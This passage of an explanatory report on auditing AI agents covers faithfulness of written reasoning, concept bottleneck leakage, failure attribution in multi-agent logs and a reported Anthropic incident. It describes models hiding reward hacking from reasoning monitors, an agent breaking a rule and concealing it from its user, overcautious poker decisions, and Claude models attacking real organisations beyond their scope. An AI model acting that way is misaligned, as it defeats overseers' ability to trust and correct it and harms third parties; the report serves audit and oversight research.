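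The step from reasoning to conclusion was weaker, at least for Haiku. It contradicted the written rule in 218 of its errors, and in 217 of them (99.5%) it was too cautious, calling, checking or folding where the rule required a raise. If Haiku were just bad at comparing two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. The decisions were also not close, as the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average. Haiku seems to have had a general preference for caution that was not in the rule it wrote down.

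Wang then told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand. Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Wang concludes that hedging partly explains the failures. That is plausible, but the test changed the agents' instructions, so it doesn't show whether the hedging sentences themselves had any effect. In the hand above, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line, so it can't have caused the call.

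A correct rule line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent only had to copy the rule word for word from its instructions. Putting a rule in the prompt did not reliably make models follow it. In a separate comparison without the four lines, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time when its prompt contained a similar rule and 53.1% when it got no guidance. Gemini did worse with the rule, matching 49.3% of the time compared with 55.9% without guidance.

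Because the lines are labelled, an auditor can find all 218 contradictions by applying the rule to the stated equity and pot odds, without knowing anything about poker. A better design would take only the equity estimate from the model and let a few lines of code choose the move. This would eliminate the contradictions but not the errors caused by poor estimates, which were the larger group for both models.

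A reason can pass this check and still be unfaithful, because the model could choose to raise and then write down an equity that justifies it. To find out whether the reasoning affected the action, someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

### Changing a step in the reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports an intervention test of this kind on an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent answers a question in steps. Another model rewrites the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity *S* of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 − *S*. Khanzadeh counts a violation when a strong change to the reasoning leaves the answer almost the same.

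In one case, the first step was altered to a denial that humans cause global warming. The agent's final answer hardly changed. Its similarity to the original answer was 0.97, so the faithfulness score was 0.03. Violations occurred in 96% of science questions and 92% of general knowledge questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions.

Khanzadeh's conclusion that much of the reasoning is theatre is stronger than the test supports. The agent could write new steps after the altered one, and Khanzadeh observes that it often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. The answer can then stay the same even if the agent needed the written reasoning to reach it. A stricter test would also hold the later steps fixed.

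The sample size is also unclear. Khanzadeh refers to 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another. The rates can't all come from 30 traces, because 96% requires at least 23 cases and 92% requires at least another 12, or 35 in total.

The difference between subjects is probably the most useful result. GPT-4o can state the cause of global warming without working it out, but it needs the intermediate results in a long calculation. A written reason is more likely to matter when the model couldn't have answered without it. A model that only checks a photo for a cracked water tank may not need its sentence about the crack to reach its answer. The same doubt applies to driving models that write a reason before they steer, which a later section covers.

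### Reasons that the software replaced

Logged reasons and actions can also match perfectly because the program forces them to. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied how agents in groups influence one another. The agents, all running the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decided whether to escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. In some runs, each agent could see the reasons its earlier partners had given.

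The model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason, but the program chose the action by a random draw. It took the probabilities the model had assigned to the two options, adjusted them for the temperature setting of 0.7, and drew from the adjusted probabilities. Suppose the model gives dismissal a probability of 60% and writes a reason for dismissing the alert. The adjustment raises the probability to about 64%, so in the other 36% of draws the program escalates the alert even though the model gave a reason for dismissing it.

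The program discarded any reason that contradicted the drawn action. If other agents were going to see the reason, the program could prompt the model for a new one that fit the action. The table shows how often this happened.

| | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Reason contradicted the action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Program obtained a new reason | 11.0% | 0% |
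| Reason left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

With reasons visible, about 84% of decisions had a recorded reason in the end, and all of these reasons matched their actions. Roughly one in eight of the reasons was a replacement the model wrote after the program chose the action. Magistrali and Shani call these replacements post hoc justifications, and they weren't trying to measure faithfulness. But a company could build the same repair step into a commercial agent to tidy up its output, and an auditor who saw only the final log couldn't detect it. The log needs to keep the discarded reason and mark the replacement.

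It should also keep the probability, as this experiment did. In the contradictory cases, the random draw decided the action, so no statement about the evidence could have explained it faithfully.

### Obeying a rule and explaining how

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scored compliance separately from the agent's account of it. Five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money at live prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026. They had to obey hard limits, take softer preferences into account, and state which rules they had checked and how they had resolved any conflicts. A program checked the trades against the rules, and a language model judged whether the written account identified the right rules and handled conflicts between them properly.

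| Model | Compliance, checked by program | Quality of account, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 | 0.511 |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between 0.847 and 0.623 has no exact meaning, but the rankings are more informative. DeepSeek came second for compliance and fourth for its accounts of its reasoning, so an auditor who read only those accounts would have underrated its compliance. Many of its permitted trades came with little sign that it had checked the rules, and some of its reasoning relied on wrong figures for its own holdings.

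GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke the limit on how much of the account they could hold in one asset. They usually had the rule right but miscalculated the total. If the limit is 30%, an agent that holds 25% of the account in one stock and buys another 10% breaks it, even though the order looks small. A rule engine with access to the account balance would have blocked such orders, however well the agent explained them.

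A high rating doesn't establish that the agent's account is faithful, because the judge assessed only what the agent wrote. Researchers also use the word "faithful" in different ways. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a reasoning step faithful if the available evidence supports it. Their software looks for unsupported steps and repairs them before the agent acts. These repairs may well improve decisions, but a well-supported step can still have no effect on which action the agent chooses.

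### Whether the reason comes before the verdict

In the insurance simulation, the model gave its answer first, so the written reason came too late to influence it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* tests the effect of making a model write its reason before its score instead of after. The model rated 54 collections of computer code from 1 to 5. Writing the reason first raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9% and cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points. The scoring instructions stayed the same, and four earlier rounds of rewriting them had produced no improvement.

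The gain is five collections, from 23 correct to 28, and the original instructions had already produced 25 correct. Only 15 of the 54 reference scores came from people. The rest came from a model tuned to imitate those people, so the test mostly measures agreement with another model. Still, putting the reason first takes almost no extra effort, and it makes it possible to test the reason's effect by changing it.

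### A training accident at Google

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google trained a small model with a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

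During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

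When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The small model was not part of any product. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An auditor therefore has to ask how the developer trained the model, which a decision record won't show. A company could unintentionally produce the same effect by rewarding its refund agent for giving reasons that customers or managers like.

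### Written reasons as evidence

Written reasons are still useful. At the end of Google's faulty training run, the model's reasoning still included nearly 64% of its shortcuts, so reading it would have exposed most of them. On coding tasks, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch cheating far better than one given only actions and outputs, and the monitor can be a weaker model than the one it checks.

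Written reasoning can also show an auditor what the final answer hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency-conversion agent based on an official Google tutorial. The agent was instructed not to do arithmetic itself and to stop and report any tool that seemed broken. When a tool returned an unexpected response, the model acknowledged in its reasoning an explicit rule and a safe way to comply, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user.

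A recorded plan to break a rule is a strong reason to investigate, but a recorded reason that cites the right rule is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, as the poker agents show.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence of why an agent acted. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research on two abilities that make written reasoning less reliable: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better general training and some design changes improve the first. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase the second, as can training on text that models wrote. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers conclude that monitoring will become harder as models grow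 more intelligent. OpenAI has so far relied partly on written reasoning to oversee its agents.

### Checks from inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers are training models to translate them. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations.

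For the refund agent, such a tool might indicate that the model was attending to the customer's message when its stated reason mentioned only the photo. The auditor would then have good reason to delete the message and run the model again. The tool's output wouldn't be conclusive, because the translation comes from a trained model and can be wrong. The tool also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a shop that rents its model from another company usually doesn't have.

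## Concept bottleneck models: named intermediate values that carry hidden information

Instead of translating a model's internal numbers afterwards, developers can train it so that some of those numbers have agreed meanings from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that does this. The model has two steps. The first, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, into a list of scores *c*, with one score for each *concept* that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur". The second, *f*, computes the decision *y* from those scores alone:

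*c* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*c*).

This design appeals to auditors because the scores contain everything the decision depended on. A radiologist who sees that the model mistook a blemish for a bone spur can change that one score and get a new severity grade. The refund agent has the same structure, with "damage visible" as a concept and the written refund rule in place of *f*.

### Three ways to train the two steps

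Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, labelled with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade, and 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 features such as wing colour. They compared three training methods:

- *Independent* training teaches *f* from the concept labels that people supplied, although in use it will receive the scores from *g*.
- *Sequential* training finishes *g* first and then teaches *f* from its scores, so *f* can adapt to them.
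- *Joint* training adjusts both steps at once to minimise the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, *g* can distort its scores to help *f*.

Jointly trained models misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independently trained models and 24.3% for sequentially trained ones. An ordinary network without named concepts misidentified 17.5%. On the x-rays, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

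The researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing scores with the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But one joint model, trained with a λ of 0.01, got slightly worse when its scores were corrected, which suggests that *f* was using something in the scores besides the concepts.

### How a score carries extra information

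Researchers call this *leakage*, meaning that a concept's score contains information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), give the example of a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so neither concept distinguishes them. But *g* can give cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse, and *f* can learn to compare the two scores. Suppose a dog gets 0.90 for fur and 0.92 for tail. If someone corrects fur to 1.00 because the dog does have fur, fur becomes the higher score and the model answers "cat".

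Joint training encourages such codes, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits. They trained *g* to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained *f* to tell from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so *f* should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so two images that are both clearly not 4s can still get different scores. Those differences carried enough information about the digits' shapes for *f* to use.

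In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave knee x-ray models only one concept each. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept produced errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single score was labelled as one clinical feature but carried most of the information the model used to predict severity. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those from the true concept.

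In the most extreme case Havasi and colleagues report, a joint model identified 82.1% of birds correctly but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of photos. Getting every concept right is hard even for an accurate model. If a model were right 95% of the time on each concept, with independent errors, it would get all 112 right in only 0.3% of photos. But a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts got them all right in 68.0% of photos.

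Leakage also occurs in models that act. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes cooking-game agents that choose their moves through a concept bottleneck. Replacing their concept estimates with the true values slightly reduced their performance, a sign of some leakage.

### Measuring leakage

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every concept score with the true yes-or-no value, one model's task accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. The second model's scores had all been on the correct side of the threshold, but *f* had relied on their exact values.

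Parisini and colleagues therefore measure the extra information directly. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the decision. If *ĉ* is the model's score for a concept and *c* is the true value, the concepts-task leakage is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

In the digits experiment, the true value of "is a 4" reveals nothing about whether a digit is odd, so any information about oddness in the model's score for "is a 4" counts as leakage. A companion measure captures what one concept's score reveals about another concept. Both measures require true concept labels for many past cases. Because both are averages, an auditor can use them as a warning about a model but not as evidence that leakage changed a particular decision.

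The measures also helped to identify causes of leakage. It rose when training put little weight on the concepts, when *f* was too simple for the task, and usually when the researchers removed about a third of the concepts. Missing concepts are probably the hardest cause to avoid, because few organisations can list everything that matters to a decision.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to pass *f* only yes-or-no values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts are useless by design. Accuracy was high when *f* received scores and fell to about 50% when it received yes-or-no values, as it should with useless concepts.

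With a full set of bird concepts, using yes-or-no values instead of scores reduces accuracy only slightly. Havasi and colleagues' yes-or-no model identified 79.5% of birds, against 82.7% for their best model with scores. They recovered most of the difference by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. This version reached 81.7%, but training took about 4.6 hours instead of 53 minutes.

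Preventing leakage lowers accuracy much more when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unnamed values in addition to the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. Its training penalized wrong decisions made after someone had corrected all the concepts, and it still responded well to corrections.

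Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and that accurate models often need it. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species. This is a good argument for a birdwatcher who wants the right species, but a weaker one for an auditor, because the 500 values bypass the named concepts. The auditor can log them and replay the decision, but can't say what they stand for. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) takes the opposite approach and penalises a score during training for containing anything beyond its own concept.

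People also rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty on 80 sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 improved the decisions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse on average than with no corrections. This is probably because *f* had learned which scores and unnamed values go together, and correcting only a few scores produces combinations that were absent from its training.

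Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for any single correction that makes the decision worse. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm fell by 93%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. The remaining harm is small, but someone who corrects one or two concepts still can't be sure of improving the decision.

### Two equally damaged coffee machines

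Suppose the shop tunes its damage model on past payouts and gives it the claimant's address along with the photo and message. Staff have paid claims from Elm Road more readily than claims from Mill Lane. Two customers, one on each street, each claim £480 for coffee machines with equally bad cracks. The model outputs "yes" for both, with a confidence of 0.81 for Elm Road and 0.79 for Mill Lane. The threshold is 0.80, so the agent pays the Elm Road claim at once and sends the other to a member of staff, who may refuse it. If the shop later trains the model on that refusal, the gap between the streets may widen.

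Both records look truthful, since the photos show damage, the scores are the ones the model produced, and replay confirms both actions. But the "confidence" field is now partly an estimate of whether staff would have paid, and neither the rule nor the stated reason mentions the address.

Payment statistics would be slow to reveal this. If the address changes the outcome for 3% of Mill Lane claims, and the agent pays about 70% of claims automatically, an auditor would need roughly 1,800 claims from each street to distinguish the gap from chance. Even then, the shop could argue that Mill Lane's machines had been less badly damaged. The table shows what three more direct tests would find.

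| Test | Elm Road claim | Mill Lane claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 0.81: paid | 0.79: sent to staff |
| Replace the score with yes or no, divided at 0.50 | Yes: paid | Yes: paid |
| Swap the two addresses | 0.79: sent to staff | 0.81: paid |
| Have a person inspect the photo and enter 1.00 for damage | 1.00: paid | 1.00: paid |

**Yes-or-no values.** This test shows that the exact score decided the Mill Lane claim, but not that the address affected the score. A blurred photo that scored 0.60 would also change from "sent to staff" to "paid". The test is also not a complete remedy, because the refund rule already reduces the score to a yes or no at 0.80. Moving the dividing line to 0.50 only moves the problem to claims that score about 0.50, and the shop loses its protection against doubtful photos.

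Yes-or-no values can also leak information in combination when an agent uses many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues invented 100 meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and recording which side each digit fell on. A model could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time from the yes-or-no values, and 92% of the time from scores.

Swapping the inputs is the only test that identifies the address as the cause. Koh and colleagues ran a similar test with birds. They trained models on images that paired each species with its own kind of background, then changed the pairings for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong and the concept models 48% to 50%, so named concepts reduced the reliance on backgrounds but didn't make the models reliable.

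A difference of 0.02 could be noise, so the auditor needs many pairs. If scores vary by about 0.02 from run to run, averaging over 50 pairs measures the effect of the address to within about 0.008. The test also detects only the effects of details the auditor thinks to swap. Swapping addresses doesn't change any expensive kitchen in the photo or any wording in the message that hints at the neighbourhood.

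Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score, can suggest what else to try. Margeloiu and colleagues made maps for the concept "leg colour", and the highlighted areas did not include the bird's leg, even in an independently trained model. They warn that the mapping methods may not suit concept models.

Parisini and colleagues found that when correcting a concept model's values by hand makes its decisions worse, this always indicates leakage, but that better decisions don't rule it out. The refund agent can't fail this test because its second step is a written rule that never learned to use the address. Entering 1.00 erases the leaked information, and the rule pays as it should. The auditor can learn more by correcting several hundred claims and listing the ones whose outcome changes. If Mill Lane appears far more often than its share of claims, the scores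 there were too low for the damage shown, but the auditor will see this only by thinking to sort the list by address.

The shop could prevent most of this by giving the damage model only the photo and training it on people's judgments of whether damage is visible, with no payout data. The address could then affect the score only through what the photo shows.

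## Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

The tests described so far examine one decision at a time. An agent that researches a question or fixes software may take dozens of steps, often with several models passing work to one another, and the step that visibly fails may only repeat an earlier mistake. Even with a complete and accurate log, an auditor must work out which step caused the failure. Researchers call this task *failure attribution* and mostly test whether language models can do it.

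### Which step to blame

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 logs from failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. For each log, annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Suppose the online shop divides its refund work among several agents. A customer returns a coffee machine without its milk jug, and the shop should refund the price paid minus £20 for the jug.

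| Step | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the order agent what the customer paid |
| 2 | Order agent | Opens the order: silver machine, list price £480, discount £96, paid £384. Notes the colour as black |
| 3 | Order agent | Reports "The customer paid £480" |
| 4 | Refund agent | Deducts £20 for the jug and proposes £460 |
| 5 | Checker | Has instructions to compare the refund with the order. Replies "480 − 20 = 460, approved" |
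| 6 | Payment agent | Pays £460 |

The failure becomes visible at step 6, when the shop pays £460 instead of £364. The earliest mistake is the wrong colour at step 2, but correcting it would not change the amount paid. Correcting the price at step 3 would lead to a refund of £364. A proper check at step 5 would also have prevented the overpayment, but step 3 came first, so it is the decisive error. The refund agent's arithmetic was right for the figure it received.

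*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it, so the decisive error here would be the checker's. The shop should probably fix both agents, but an auditor who names only one has to state which definition they used.

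Both definitions also depend on what would have happened if a step had been corrected. The log can't show that a correct step 3 would have led to a correct refund, because the refund agent might still have made a mistake. With language models, the most accurate answer may be a success rate, such as the correction working in nine reruns out of ten.

### How often a model finds the step

In the first tests on Who&When, a model searched the log in one of three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and only 14.2% for naming the step.

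*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested these methods with newer models and compared them with five more recent methods, including its own. The table gives its results with GLM-5.2 next to the 2025 figures. With this model, ErrorProbe, which works backwards from visible symptoms, was the best of the rival methods at identifying the step.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
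| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA first uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses one step as the decisive error. In one Who&When log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong answer at step 19. The table had the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count back to step 16, as the annotators had.

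DeFA's shortlist included the step with the decisive error in 83.2% of logs, but DeFA chose that step in only 52.7%. An auditor would therefore do better to ask for the shortlist than for a single answer. The model that read the whole log at once was within one step of the right answer 46.7% of the time, so the neighbouring steps are also worth reading.

Long logs remain difficult. DeFA found the right step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents another method that traces how errors spread, and reports that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the decisive step than at identifying the responsible agent.

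### Errors that researchers planted

Annotating real failures is slow, so *Who&When Pro* generates failures instead. Its pipeline replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so the decisive step is already known. The pipeline produced 12,326 of these failures. DeFA identified the correct step in 80.3% of the 300 text logs that Deng and colleagues selected.

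That figure probably overstates how well such methods would do in a real investigation. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a program could find the planted errors without comparing steps. A simple classifier that judged each step by its words alone found the error in all 311 logs from an agent that plays text games. Planting the error had also left the later steps without written reasoning, so a rule that chose the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

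Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost about 4 points. On a different dataset with both planted and natural failures, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The planted and natural failures came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of this gap.

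DeFA's models weren't trained on the labels, so they may not have relied on these clues. Even so, DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When is a better guide for an auditor, because nobody planted those failures. *AgenTracer* gives some evidence that planted errors can still help in training. It used them, along with replayed runs, to train a small model that outperformed much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

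### What makes the search easier

Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from these logs. In the refund example, a log of outputs alone would contain "The customer paid £480" but not the order itself, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the order agent had misread the price or the shop's database was wrong.

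To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that includes each agent's inputs and settings and the design of the whole system. The table shows how extra information changed accuracy on TraceElephant and how much DeFA gained from its maps on Who&When.

| Change | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record instead of outputs only | 54% → 66% | 17% → 30% |
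| Right answer to the task supplied | 59.1% → 65.9% | 26.1% → 30.3% |
| Reruns from the suspected step | 65.9% → 66.7% | 30.3% → 33.3% |
| Maps of how information and errors spread (DeFA) | 53.8% → 72.3% | 36.4% → 52.7% |

Recording the inputs made the largest difference on TraceElephant. The gain from reruns was six more logs out of 220, which could be chance. Having the right answer helped more than reruns did, but an auditor often doesn't have it. For example, an auditor may know from a complaint that a customer is unhappy with a refund, but not what the refund should have been.

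DeFA has to infer its maps from the text, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a missing or mistaken link can lead it to the wrong step. A company could avoid much of this guesswork by having each agent record where it got every value. In the refund log, the order agent would have recorded that its "paid" figure came from the field "list price", and a one-line check could have stopped the refund.

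Early errors can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the systems in TraceElephant, a central agent plans the work and assigns it to other agents. Accuracy at identifying the step with the decisive error was 52% when that step was in the last third of the log and 8% when it was in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step that depends on it fails.

People also disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues had experts annotate the failures independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. By a common rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The experts settled uncertain cases by discussion, so the final labels may be better than these figures suggest. Still,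 a program that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong, and auditors should get a second opinion on the step they choose.

### An investigation at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth.

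Finding the relevant logs took two searches. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

The transcripts contain the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The three that Anthropic studied most closely each contain about 1,300 to 2,100 actions, making them far longer than any log in Who&When. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation, as the models often wrote. In September, it withdrew that conclusion, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

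The investigators also gathered evidence by pausing copies of a run and asking the model questions, examining its activations, and running intervention tests, in which they edited a transcript and let the model continue from there.

For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, the investigators added signs that the systems around it were real, just before the point where it committed to a harmful plan. This raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A statement that it had definitely reached the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief about whether the systems were real therefore had some influence on its actions, but much less than its written reasoning suggested.

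Anthropic also describes Mythos 5's reading of the evidence as biased. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in the results of only about 1% of its actions.

Claude Opus 4.7's mistaken belief was instead about permission. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to act against the company. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it did so, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

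An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised a real company's name. When the investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the log, though accurate, recorded an unusual outcome. Anyone reading only that log would probably credit the model with good judgment.

Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence of its actions or evade oversight. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that a question was private, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates activations into text also produced signs that the model believed its surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where it described them as simulated. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak, and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning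 was misleading.

The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm. An auditor should therefore read a log both with and without the model's explanations.

Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The reruns used simulated responses from outside systems, and other models graded most of the results. The evaluation organisation METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

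The definition of a decisive error fits these incidents poorly because it covers only steps in the log. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended, but no model made the mistake of leaving it connected. The lack of a way to abandon a broken task also mattered. When the investigators gave the internal research model a command for doing so, it used the command in every rerun soon after its assigned target went offline. Vehicle crash investigators, covered in later sections, also have to look beyond the vehicle's log.

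Isolating the test environment is not always the obvious fix. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

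## Robots that choose from a fixed list of skills

The models in Anthropic's incidents could run almost any command they wrote. A robot that can only pick from a fixed list of skills gives an auditor an easier starting point, because the list contains every option the robot had at each step. Google's robotics researchers built an early example, SayCan, in 2022. Its error rates are out of date because today's language models are far better than the one it used. But its decision rule is simple and can produce an unusually readable record.

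### How SayCan chooses

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tested SayCan on a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Each skill on the robot's list has a short name, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". When someone makes a request, SayCan computes two numbers for every skill.

The first is *usefulness*, the probability that Google's language model PaLM gives to the skill's name as the next step of a plan. PaLM doesn't write the plan freely. The program only takes its probabilities for the names on the list, so PaLM can't send the robot to fetch a vacuum cleaner that doesn't exist. The second number is *success*, an estimate of the chance that the skill would work from the robot's current situation. The program multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

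score = *p*(useful | request and steps so far) × *p*(success | current situation).

It then adds the skill's name to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. The multiplication is based on the assumption that a failed skill does nothing to fulfil the request.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot's gripper is empty and the sponge is five metres away. The usefulness figures below are invented.

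| Skill | Usefulness | Success | Product |
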